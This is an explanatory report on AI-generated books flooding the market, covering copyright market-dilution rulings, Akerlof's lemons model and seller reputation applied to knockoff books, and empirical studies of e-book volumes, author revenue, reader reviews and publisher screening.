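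The US Copyright Office endorsed the theory on May 9, 2025, in a "pre-publication" report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. It conceded that this was "uncharted territory" but pointed out that the statute refers to any "effect" on the potential market. It reasoned that if thousands of AI romance novels go on sale, the human-written romance novels in the training data are likely to sell fewer copies, and readers will have more trouble finding them. It also counted harm from imitations of an author's style, even though copyright doesn't protect style. The Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Office, the day before the report came out and the head of the Office the day after. The Office had not issued a final version by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025).

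Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California gave the theory its fullest judicial defense in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, decided on June 25, 2025. Thirteen authors, mostly well-known novelists, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria rejected their two main arguments. He found that Llama wasn't a substitute for the books because it could not reproduce more than 50 words of any of them. He also refused to count lost training fees as harm, because that would assume that Meta needed a license, which was the question before the court.

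He considered dilution much more promising. When a reader buys an AI romance instead of a human one, the lost sale weakens the incentive to write, which copyright exists to preserve. He expected Agatha Christie's sales to be safe, but thought AI books could prevent the next Christie from getting noticed. He expected gardening guides to be more vulnerable than novels, because readers care less about who wrote them.

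Meta argued that relevant harm can come only from outputs that copy protected expression, and that courts had always tolerated competition from new works. Chhabria answered that earlier cases involved one competing work at a time, whereas a model can generate millions. He also didn't regard Llama's competition as legitimate, because Llama had become better at writing by learning from the authors' expression.

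The authors still lost, because they had barely mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of it. Chhabria said the court would have had to assume that people could and would use Llama to write books, that readers would buy those books instead of the plaintiffs' in particular, and that training on copyrighted books made Llama meaningfully better at writing them. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the authors' sales after the release of Llama 3. The style experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon may help future plaintiffs support the assumption about training, and researchers have begun to measure the effect on book sales.

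Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the same court had rejected the idea. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also leads to more competing books. Chhabria thought the analogy was a poor one because no child can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. The judges also disagreed about piracy, as *Training on Trial* (2026) explains. Alsup found the use of pirated books infringing, which led to one of the largest copyright settlements in US history. Chhabria didn't treat the books' source as decisive.

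Critics object that the theory turns ordinary competition into a legal injury. Public Knowledge's *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI* describes it as the idea that too much creative work is bad. The Authors Alliance, a group that favors broad access to creative work, argues in a brief in the OpenAI copyright litigation that a rule written for AI will not stay limited to AI. This worry is reasonable, since other writing tools also increase competition for existing authors.

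Authors' claims depend largely on whether copyright protects them only from copying of their expression or also from losing their livelihood to a product built on it. Even on the second view, an author has to show that the training caused the harm. Chhabria said the right comparison was with a model trained without copyrighted books, not with a world that has no AI. If a model trained only on old and licensed books could flood the market almost as well, the copying would have caused little of the damage. He thought such a model would be less able to do so, but that is a factual question, and his view may not hold for every kind of book.

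The developer lost the first federal appeals ruling on AI training, but the decision doesn't settle the dispute over dilution. Ross Intelligence had copied Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held on September 29, 2026, that this wasn't fair use, because Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose. The court stressed that the case didn't involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A romance novel generated by a chatbot competes less directly with any one book in the training data than Ross's tool did with Westlaw.

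Even a clear victory for the theory would do little about knockoffs. The defendant would be the company that trained the model, not the person selling "Joana Stern," and Chhabria expected that a losing developer would often pay for a license. Authors would then be paid for the use of their books, but shoppers would still see the knockoffs listed beside them.

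## What does economic theory predict when buyers cannot tell?

If buyers can't tell authorized works from knockoffs, they will pay only what an average book is worth to them, and authors who need more than that will stop writing. Economists call this a lemons market. Books fit the theory only partly, because readers learn something from samples, reviews and an author's earlier work. A slow loss of new titles, starting with unknown authors, is therefore more likely than a sudden collapse.

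### Akerlof's argument with book prices

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) begins with used cars. Owners know whether their cars are bad ("lemons"), but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars still on sale.

The same can happen with books. Suppose a shop sells guides to one subject. A reader values a genuine guide at $12 and a knockoff at $2. The genuine author needs $8 a copy to make the work worthwhile, while a knockoff costs its seller $1. Readers can't tell the guides apart, but they know the share q that is genuine. They don't mind risk, they buy only once, and sellers can charge what an average guide is worth to them. The price is then

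12q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 10q dollars.

The price is $10 if 80% of the guides are genuine and $8 if 60% are. Below 60%, genuine authors earn less than they need, so they leave the market. Only knockoffs remain, and the price falls to $2.

Knockoffs reduce genuine authors' income well before they drive those authors out. When 80% of guides are genuine, authors get $10 for a guide worth $12 to readers, while the knockoff seller gets $10 for one worth $2. Readers break even on average, because the price already allows for the fakes. Once the authors have left, readers who would pay $12 for a genuine guide can no longer trade with authors who would accept $8. Akerlof counts this lost business as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose.

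The argument also assumes that buyers know what share of the guides are knockoffs. If half are knockoffs but readers believe all of them are genuine, readers will keep paying $12 and the authors will stay until word of the fakes gets around. Until then, readers overpay by $5 a copy on average.

Authors need different prices, so they may leave in stages. Suppose 100 genuine guides compete with 60 knockoffs, and a quarter of the authors need $9 a copy, a quarter $8, a quarter $6 and a quarter $4. The price starts at $8.25, so authors who need $9 leave. With 75 genuine guides left, the price falls to $7.56 and authors who need $8 leave. The price then settles at about $6.55, which is enough to keep the other 50 genuine guides on the market.

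Akerlof also showed that a market can disappear. In a dollar version of his example, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only cars they value below $1,000. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

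### When buyers can tell a little

Readers have some ability to tell genuine guides from knockoffs, so suppose they classify each kind correctly 60% of the time, slightly better than ordinary readers usually do with AI text. Suppose also that 50 of 100 guides are genuine. Of those, 30 look genuine to a reader and 20 look fake. Of the 50 knockoffs, 20 look genuine and 30 look fake.

A guide that looks genuine therefore has a 60% chance of being genuine, and a reader will pay 2 + 10 × 0.6 = $8 for it. One that looks fake still has a 40% chance of being genuine, so a reader will pay $6. The genuine author sells 60% of copies at $8 and 40% at $6, an average of $7.20. If readers could only guess, the average would be $7.00, so their skill earns the author only 20 cents more a copy, which still leaves the average below the $8 the author needs.

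If buyers judge a guide correctly with probability *a* and half the guides are genuine, the author's average price is 2 + 10 × [*a*² + (1 − *a*)²]. This reaches $8 when *a* is about 0.72. The table gives the average price at several levels of accuracy, along with the share of genuine guides below which authors would leave.

| Buyers' accuracy | Author's average price when half the guides are genuine | Authors leave when the genuine share falls below |
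|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | $7.00 | 60% |
| 60% | $7.20 | 58% |
| 72% | about $8.00 | about 50% |
| 90% | $10.20 | 18% |

The tipping point depends heavily on the skill of good detectors and hardly at all on that of ordinary readers. The calculation assumes that each reader pays according to their own judgment. A real shop posts one price, so doubtful readers buy nothing instead of paying less. At $8, a genuine guide would sell to 60% of the readers who considered it and a knockoff to 40%. Falling sales may therefore be an earlier sign of trouble than falling prices.

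### Where books differ from used cars

Authors do most of the work before the first sale. The $8 a copy might stand for $40,000 worth of work spread over 5,000 copies, and delivering another e-book costs almost nothing. An author who has finished a guide will therefore keep selling it at $7, or even $2, but she leaves the market by not writing the next one. The number of books on sale would not fall for years, and the missing titles would be hard to notice. Lost sales make the problem worse, because an author who sells 4,000 copies instead of 5,000 needs $10 a copy to cover the same work.

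Readers can also learn about quality from samples and reviews, which Akerlof's basic example leaves out, and they may be able to return the book. Akerlof lists guarantees among the remedies for a lemons market because they shift the risk from the buyer to the seller, but a money-back guarantee helps only readers who notice that something is wrong. Suppose half the guides are knockoffs, and half the people who buy a knockoff notice and get their money back. Readers would then pay up to about $8.67 instead of $7, enough to keep the genuine author in business.

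Subscriptions weaken the lemons problem in another way. In Amazon's Kindle Unlimited, readers pay a flat monthly fee, and authors share a pool of money according to the pages people read. If the pool is $1 million and subscribers read 200 million pages, each page earns half a cent. A 300-page guide that a reader finishes then earns $1.50, while a bad knockoff that she drops after 20 pages earns 10 cents. But if readers finish enough AI books to add 50 million pages and Amazon doesn't enlarge the pool, the rate falls to 0.4 cents, and authors whose readership hasn't changed lose a fifth of their income from the service.

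That loss would be market dilution, the harm that authors allege in court. The lemons argument, by contrast, requires a knockoff to be worth less to the reader than the genuine guide. If readers value both at $12, the average guide is worth $12 no matter how many are AI-made, so buyers' inability to tell them apart can't lower the price. Competition can still lower it, because a seller whose guide costs $1 a copy to produce can charge $3.

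In a lemons market, a trustworthy label would let the genuine author charge more, but it would do little for an author whose readers are just as happy with the cheaper book. Many readers probably fall in between, and would enjoy the text but pay less for it if they knew where it came from. For these readers, a book's origin is itself a hidden quality, so a label would still affect what they pay.

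Authors under this pressure may also start using AI instead of giving up. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models creators who choose between human and AI work on a platform with imperfect detection. When the AI's quality is moderate, creators whose audiences care about authenticity keep doing the work themselves, and the others switch. Above a certain quality, everyone switches because the benefits outweigh the risk that the platform will label the work as AI and audiences will value it less. Books sold under real authors' names could then contain little human prose.

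### Why established names have an advantage

A seller who expects to sell again has a reason not to cheat. Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) calculates how much extra a good seller must earn for honesty to pay. His earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the calculation in more detail.

Take an author known for good guides, which cost $8 a copy to produce. She could put her name on a $1 knockoff instead, sell it at her usual price p, and earn p − 1 before readers catch on and stop buying. If she stays honest, she earns p − 8 now and again with every later book. Let r be the interest that money would earn between one book and the next. Her honest income is then worth (p − 8) × (1 + r)/r today. The two choices are equally attractive when

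p = 8 + r × (8 − 1).

At an r of 10%, the price must be $8.70. The extra 70 cents is the reputation premium. At any lower price, the author would earn more by cheating.

The premium grows with the time between books. At 10% interest a year, an author who publishes every two years needs $9.47 a copy. One who publishes every five years needs $12.27, more than the reader's $12, so reputation alone can't keep her honest. The premium also grows if readers often miss a drop in quality. If they notice only half the time, the two-year author needs $10.94, and if they never notice, no premium is large enough. Reputation should therefore protect readers better against bad books than against good books with a false account of who wrote them.

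A newcomer has no record, so in Shapiro's model readers will pay only what the worst product costs to make, which is $1 here. If newcomers could charge more, sellers of junk would enter, sell once and disappear. An honest new author therefore loses $7 on every copy of her first book, or $7,000 on 1,000 copies, and earns it back through the premium on later books. Because the premium exactly repays the loss, Shapiro concludes that reputation need not be a barrier to entry. That conclusion assumes the seller can wait, but many first-time authors don't have $7,000 to lose or don't know whether they will write a second book.

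In the model, cheaper AI knockoffs would also make a known name more valuable and harder to acquire. If the cost of a knockoff falls from $3 to $1 a copy, the newcomer's loss rises from $5 to $7 a copy, and the established author's premium at 10% rises from 50 to 70 cents. A shop that removed the worst knockoffs would bring both the loss and the premium back down, though Shapiro points out that such a minimum standard also takes away cheap products that some buyers want.

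Impersonation gets around all of this, because someone who sells a book under Jane Friedman's name can skip the loss-making first book and cheat at once, using the reputation she built. Akerlof valued brand names partly because disappointed customers can retaliate by not buying again, but a seller who invents a new pen name for each batch of books has no regular customers to lose.

Even real reputations work imperfectly. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, attributes this to the delay between producing something good and being rewarded for it. But Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, shows that good sellers can end up with more customers even when buyers judge quality poorly after use, because fewer of their customers leave and word of mouth brings in new ones. So an unknown author could still build a readership if enough early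 readers recommend her book.

### A laboratory market with hidden quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people behave in a market with lemons. The products were simulated AI systems, not books. Each of 330 online participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether a skin image showed cancer. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and they earned about 10 cents for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. (One passage in the paper has the lemons wrong 15% of the time, but that doesn't fit its payoff calculations.)

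Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Someone choosing a system at random would be right 67.5% of the time with three lemons, 45% with six and 22.5% with nine. Participants who had no way of telling the systems apart therefore had reason to use them only when there were three lemons.

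Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. One group, which faced nine lemons, had enough information to identify the good system with certainty.

Participants reacted to the number of lemons, but much too weakly. Across the groups with no information or only the accuracy score, they handed over 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. Participants who saw only names overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates barely improved over the 30 rounds, even though they learned after every decision whether it had been correct. If book buyers behave similarly, they will be too suspicious of authors when there are few knockoffs and not suspicious enough when there are many.

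The accuracy score didn't lead people to use the systems more often, but it helped them choose better ones. They got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten when there were three lemons and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Three of the four high-scoring systems were then lemons, so even careful participants would usually have picked a bad one. An imperfect signal of quality may therefore stop helping buyers when lemons are very common, which is when they need it most.

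Participants with full information handed over only 57.7% of decisions to the AI system, although they could identify one that was right 90% of the time. On average, they earned 147 coins (about 50 cents) less than if they had used it every time. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and remaining distrust of AI as possible reasons. Some of these are specific to AI, so readers offered a guide that is certain to be genuine might respond differently.

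The experiment tested the buyers' side of Akerlof's argument, and buyers withdrew more slowly than a well-informed, calculating buyer would. It didn't test whether lemons drive out good products, because the researchers fixed the price and no seller could leave.

### Application letters after ChatGPT

There is evidence from real transactions in the job market. Applicants know their own ability but employers don't, so employers look for signals of it. A signal works if it is easier for good applicants to send than for bad ones, as the economist Michael Spence argued in 1973. A letter tailored to the job used to be such a signal because writing one took effort.

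Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened to that signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short online jobs. Employers there get around 60 applications within minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application includes a price and a short letter. The researchers used a language model to score the letters, mainly on how closely they addressed the job.

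Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between letters) improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67 (the average bid was about $149). By spring and summer 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85. Letter scores had also stopped predicting whether the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer to write tended to score lower, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The value of a better reputation score, which reflects an applicant's past work on the site, rose from $27.96 to $46.24.

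The market kept working even though applications per job more than doubled. The share of jobs that ended in a hire was 97% of its earlier level, and the completion rate was 99%. To separate the loss of the signal from AI's other effects, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and removed the letters. In this model, applicants in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth were hired 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%.

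More able applicants lost out because they tended to need higher pay and could no longer show why they were worth it. If they had also been the cheapest, employers would have chosen them on price alone. Genuine authors are in the same position, since their books cost more to produce than knockoffs. The simulation removes the letters' signal completely, but real employers still gave the letters some weight in 2024, so these figures probably overstate the actual effect at that time.

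Readers could once infer something similar from a book's length and polish, because few people would write 300 competent pages on a subject they knew nothing about. The comparison is limited, because an employer uses a letter only to predict how well an applicant will program, while a reader is buying the book itself. Good prose therefore has some value to a reader even if it misleads them about the author's knowledge.

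Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) looked more closely at the same site's AI letter tool in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. The site introduced the tool in April 2023 for members on certain paid plans, and the study covers 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs over eight months. After the launch, the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and by more among employers who had recently hired for similar work. The link between reputation scores and replies strengthened by 22%, which could favor established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but caution that eight months may be too short to show the long-term effect.

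## What has happened in the book market so far?

Amazon now gets about three times as many new e-books a month as it did before ChatGPT, and AI accounts for most of the increase. Readers have probably gained a little from the extra choice. Human authors are publishing about as many books as before, but in most genres a new self-published novel earned less in 2025 than in 2023. Average quality has fallen, as the lemons model predicts, but good authors haven't left in visible numbers and prices haven't collapsed.

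### Counting the new books

The figure of 300,000 new e-books a month comes from *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), a paper by two business school professors that was released in January and revised in May. Amazon publishes no list of its titles, so they searched its site for English-language e-books in each of 30 categories for every month from 2020 to 2025. They found about ten million titles, drew a random sample of about 331,000, and weighted it to match the full set.

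New titles held steady at around 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025. The busiest month of 2025 brought nine times as many travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and 3.5 times as many biographies and memoirs, but only 1.3 times as many titles in general literature and fiction. The increase appeared later in official records. New ISBNs, the numbers that identify each edition of a book, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, probably because many self-publishers never register one. In 2025, US self-published titles in those records rose from 2.5 million to more than 3.5 million, according to Krass in *AI-Assisted Writing*.

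Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, an AI-text detector. They counted a book as containing AI text unless Pangram classified the whole preview as human-written. In the table, the number of books without AI text is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | Books without AI text | Gain to readers from AI books |
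|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0% | about 1.3 million | none |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million | 7.2% |

The rise in releases since 2022 supports the detector's results. If AI had produced every title above the 2022 level, AI books would make up 58% of releases in 2025, close to the detector's estimate of 53%.

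Amazon doesn't publish sales figures either, so the researchers used the number of customer ratings as a stand-in for readership. In separate data that included both, ratings and sales had a correlation of about 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months, so ratings are a usable but rough guide. Because newer books have had less time to collect ratings, the researchers checked the same titles in February and April 2026, worked out how fast books gain ratings at each age, and projected each book's total at its sixth anniversary. For a book released in December 2025, most of that total is a projection.

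On this measure, an AI book attracts 61% fewer ratings than a human-written book from the same category and month. AI books also have worse sales ranks and average 4.2 stars, compared with 4.5 for human-written books.

Much of the gap in ratings between AI books and others reflects who uses AI. Reimers and Waldfogel collected every book released since 2008 in eight small subcategories, such as world history and women sleuths, to follow individual authors. Since 2023, more than 40% of the books by newcomers have contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors. Among returning authors, the more successful ones used it less. In 2025, AI books in these subcategories had 78% fewer ratings than other books, but only 29% fewer than non-AI books by the same author.

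The gap is also shrinking. Between books by different authors, it was 89% in 2023. The researchers attribute part of the change to better technology, but the gap between books by the same author fell only from 35% to 29%, which is within the margin of error. The larger change across authors suggests that more capable writers have started to use AI.

Established authors, those who published their first book between 2010 and 2022, released more books from 2024 onward than expected from their earlier output. The count includes any books they wrote with AI and doesn't measure their earnings.

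### What the extra choice was worth to readers

The last column of the table shows the estimated change in consumer surplus, the difference between what a book is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. Nobody can observe this directly, so Reimers and Waldfogel infer it with a nested logit model, a standard tool for estimating demand from market shares.

In the model, each reader compares all of the year's new books with doing something else and picks whatever appeals most. If many people read a book, the researchers infer that it has high average appeal at its price. A number between 0 and 1, σ, measures how readily readers swap one book for another. If σ is close to 1, a reader whose chosen book disappeared would pick up another and lose almost nothing. If σ is 0, other books are no better a replacement than any other pastime. The researchers use 0.443, an estimate from their earlier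 work on book reviews. They then calculate how much worse off readers would be without the AI books.

New books take up only a small part of the market that the model allows for, which is ten purchases a year for every person in the US. The calculation therefore reduces to roughly

gain = 1 / (1 − a)^(1 − σ) − 1

where *a* is the AI books' share of all use. Working backward from the reported 7.2%, AI books had about 12% of the use of new books in 2025, up from less than 1% in 2023. They made up more than half of the titles that year, so most of them attracted almost nobody. The gain depends heavily on σ. It would be 9.8% if σ were 0.25, and 3.2% if σ were 0.75.

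Few of the extra books reached the top. In categories that grew quickly, the 200 most-rated new titles each month did no better than before, but titles further down the list did better. Readers therefore gained mainly from more books of middling appeal, many of them cheap.

Reimers and Waldfogel define a book's quality as whatever leads people to buy it, so their model counts every purchase as evidence that the book was worth buying. This is reasonable if buyers know what they are getting. But a reader who pays $7 for a guide that turns out to be a knockoff worth $2 has lost $5, and the model counts the purchase as a benefit. Because the model uses ratings to measure readership, a one-star rating from a cheated buyer raises a book's measured appeal as much as a five-star rating does. The scathing reviews of the AI-generated Charlie Kirk biography, for example, would have raised its measured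 appeal.

The 7% is therefore probably too high, but it's hard to say by how much without knowing how many buyers were misled. The average of 4.2 stars suggests that most people who rated an AI book were fairly satisfied, though some of those ratings may be fake. The estimate also leaves out the time readers spend sorting through poor books. The economics blog Conversable Economist calls the result a modest social gain if people can easily ignore the low-quality output. That is harder for a shopper who finds ten imitations of Joanna Stern's book beside the original.

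The comparison also assumes that human authors would have published the same titles at the same prices without AI. That assumption is safer for 2025 than for later years, because authors leave the market slowly.

### What authors earned

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, published in July 2026, examines the sellers' side of the same market. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, who ran the experiment on authors' styles, wrote it with Xinyue Liu. They studied 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Buyers were not told whether any of the books contained AI text.

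The study has better data than ratings and previews. A large publisher supplied daily sales, prices and ranks through June 2026. The researchers got the full texts by emailing authors, borrowing from libraries and buying the rest. They then ran the texts through Pangram. The figures below cover each book's launch, meaning its advance orders and first 90 days on sale.

| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
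|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with more than 25% AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, but their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in spring 2026. A few did very well, including one that sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut.

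In the study's sample, the stock of released books was 38 times as large in early 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, while quarterly revenue was only 8.9 times as large. These figures can mislead because the sample contains no books from before January 2023, so its stock starts near zero. If authors released exactly 1,000 novels every quarter and none of them used AI, the sample would hold 13,000 books after 13 quarters, 13 times as many as at the start. Quarterly revenue would grow by less, since books tend to sell best when new, and revenue per book would fall even though the market had not changed.

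Comparing launches avoids this problem. The researchers took each book's revenue from advance orders and its first 90 days, and averaged it over the books that sold at least one copy. This compares a 2025 novel with a 2023 novel at the same age and leaves out the growing stock of older titles. By this measure, revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so weak AI books pulling down the average can't be the whole explanation.

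Revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell, so the result depends on which years the researchers compare. A few big hits can also shift the average. The researchers left out any title whose sales rank never got better than 1.5 million. Older books had more time to reach that rank, so the 2023 group may include more weak sellers, which would make the true decline larger than reported.

As evidence that AI caused the fall, the researchers point to fantasy and horror, the genre group where AI arrived last and spread least. Revenue per book there rose by 21% overall and by 35% for books without AI text. One genre group is weak evidence, though, and science fiction fits this explanation less well. AI books gained top positions there faster than in most genres, yet average revenue per book rose by 4%. For books without AI text, it fell.

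Novels without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 sales positions in months and genres with few AI books, and about 63% where AI books were most common. Some of that drop would be expected even if the AI books were no better, because a larger group takes more of the places. The top 25 includes only books in the sample, so it isn't the list that a shopper sees. The researchers don't claim that these associations show a cause.

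Part of the growth comes from the same authors publishing more books. Of 385 authors who kept publishing books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 released more books a month than before. Krass mentions Coral Hart, a writer who reportedly published 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per title.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

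Readers can gain from a larger supply of books while authors lose sales. If 120 novels compete for sales that used to go to 100, readers have more to choose from, but the average novel sells a sixth fewer copies. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate the effect on readers and find it positive. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* measures the effect on authors and finds the dilution that they allege in court. It acknowledges that readers may benefit from variety and lower prices, and leaves the net effect open.

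The two studies also sampled different books. Reimers and Waldfogel included nonfiction, traditionally published books and books that hardly anyone bought, while the other study covers only self-published fiction that sold at least occasionally. AI text is most common in travel, computing and business books, which helps explain why it appears in 53% of Reimers and Waldfogel's sample in 2025, while only 20% of the titles in the other study contain a substantial amount.

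The studies conflict over human-written books. One found that their ratings stayed about level through 2025, while the other found that revenue per book without AI text fell. The detection methods may explain some of this. A novel with a human-written opening and AI-written later chapters would count as human in a test of 1,000 words but not in a test of the full text. The two groups of "human" books therefore differ, although it isn't clear how this affects the results. Ratings also don't reflect price, and the most recent ones rely on projection. A decline in self-published romance and crime could easily disappear in an average over 30 categories. For the earnings of genre novelists, the full-text study is the better guide because it uses actual sales.

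Neither study isolates knockoffs of named works, because both rely on a detector that checks only for AI text. Knockoffs that Amazon had already removed wouldn't appear in its search results, so Reimers and Waldfogel probably counted too few. Most of the documented knockoffs are nonfiction, which the other study leaves out.

The nearest evidence is the full-text study's measure of borrowed language. The researchers looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in no more than five books in Google's index and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI content, 38% in the 50 top-earning novels with none, and 19% in a comparison group of literary prize winners and finalists. The measure adds up small overlaps with many books, so it can't show that a novel copied any particular one. The high figure for novels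 without AI text suggests that popular genre fiction shares a lot of phrasing even when people write it.

### Do buyers complain?

Reviews are one of the few places where buyers can warn each other. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, mostly those that customers had voted most helpful. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. A second model scored a fifth of the reviews as a check, and Dibia went through all the flagged reviews by hand.

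The model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%, though two of them did not mention AI. Accusations were most common for books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 critical reviews made them, all about the same three titles. In every other category the share was below 6%. Since these are critical reviews of bestsellers, they don't show how many buyers overall were suspicious or how many AI books went unnoticed.

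Many of the accusations were weak. Seven of the 36 genuine ones gave no evidence, and most of the rest relied on bland style, thin content or poor writing. Another seven pointed to visible AI output, such as odd images, or to an author who didn't seem to exist. Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Readers may be using "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic prose, which would make it less useful as a warning. Among reviewers who strongly criticized a book as shallow, 13% blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4% if it was about history, self-help or gardening.

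The accusations had no visible effect on sales. The 20 accused books had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, against 7.0 for the 51 others (lower is better), and the difference could easily be chance. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so a book whose sales collapsed after accusations would not be in the data. The most-accused book averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews, so shoppers who looked only at the stars would not have known that half of its 18 most helpful critical reviews said AI had written it.

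### When publishers and shops check the books

Traditional publishers are supposed to check books for readers, and *Shy Girl* shows how that can fail. Hachette withdrew the horror novel on March 19, 2026, shortly before its planned US release. Readers had been raising concerns about AI use for months, but the company acted only after the New York Times approached it with evidence, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). Somers's *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated* (2026) reported the cancellation the next day. Hachette also discontinued the British edition, which had been on sale since the previous autumn and had sold around 1,800 print copies, according to Newswav's *Horror novel reportedly pulled from publication after suspected use of AI*.

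According to the University of Liverpool article, the author denies using AI herself and says that an acquaintance she had hired did. If a collaborator can add AI text, an honest answer from the author may not be enough, but publishers often have little other evidence. *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (McGrath, 2026) reports that Coach House Books in Toronto asks its writers to be open about AI because its editorial director considers the detection tools unreliable.

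Accusations have continued since. The Canadian Press' *Quebec publisher halts promotion of book in AI controversy amid new allegations* (2026) describes a dispute over an award-winning novel. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, a novelist whose agent reportedly dropped her book says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove she wrote it.

Self-publishing shops face the problem on a much larger scale. Kobo, an e-book company, rejected 45% of the titles submitted to its self-publishing service in 2025. Its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, attributes more than 80% of those rejections to very poor books that appeared to be AI-generated, according to The Next Web's *Kobo rejected 45% of self-published books last year, mostly over AI* (2026). By his estimate, such books made up more than 36% of all submissions. Lopes (2026), in *Kobo rejeita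 centenas de milhares de livros*, reports Tamblyn's example of an unknown "publisher" that submitted about 1,000 books and turned out to be three language models.

Kobo itself judged which books were AI-generated. Holloway's *Kobo CEO Reveals 45% of Self-Published Submissions Rejected for Suspected AI Content* quotes Tamblyn as saying the books were AI-generated "best we could tell." Kobo hasn't published its total number of submissions or explained how it identifies AI text. The detection software it tried both flagged human writing as AI and missed AI text, so Kobo mainly rejects books for poor quality. Kobo Writing Life's *Why was my Book Rejected or Blocked* says that every submission goes through a quality check and that the company emails authors a reason if it declines their book.

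In effect, Kobo has set the minimum standard from Shapiro's model of reputation, which should help honest newcomers. A well-written knockoff would still meet it, and some human authors who write clumsily will have lost their place. Kobo doesn't ban all use of AI, because authors also use it for research and editing. Amazon leaves more of the sorting to buyers, though it limits how many books each seller can upload. Krass puts the limit at ten a week, which still allows one person to publish 520 books a year.

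### How the lemons predictions have fared

Prices haven't fallen in the genre-fiction data. Between early 2023 and early 2026, quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold and copies sold grew 7.3-fold, so revenue per copy rose about 22%, though the mix of books also changed, so this isn't a clean measure of price. Books with substantial AI text brought in only about 8% less per copy than books with none, roughly what we would expect if buyers couldn't tell them apart. Across all of Amazon's categories the gap is much wider, about $8 for books with substantial AI text against $16.50 for human-written ones, but the human-written group includes many expensive professional and academic titles.

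If buyers cannot tell authorized books from knockoffs, sales in a shop with posted prices should fall before prices do. The fall in revenue per novel fits that pattern, but it is equally consistent with market dilution. Neither market study has data on what buyers believed when they chose a book, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

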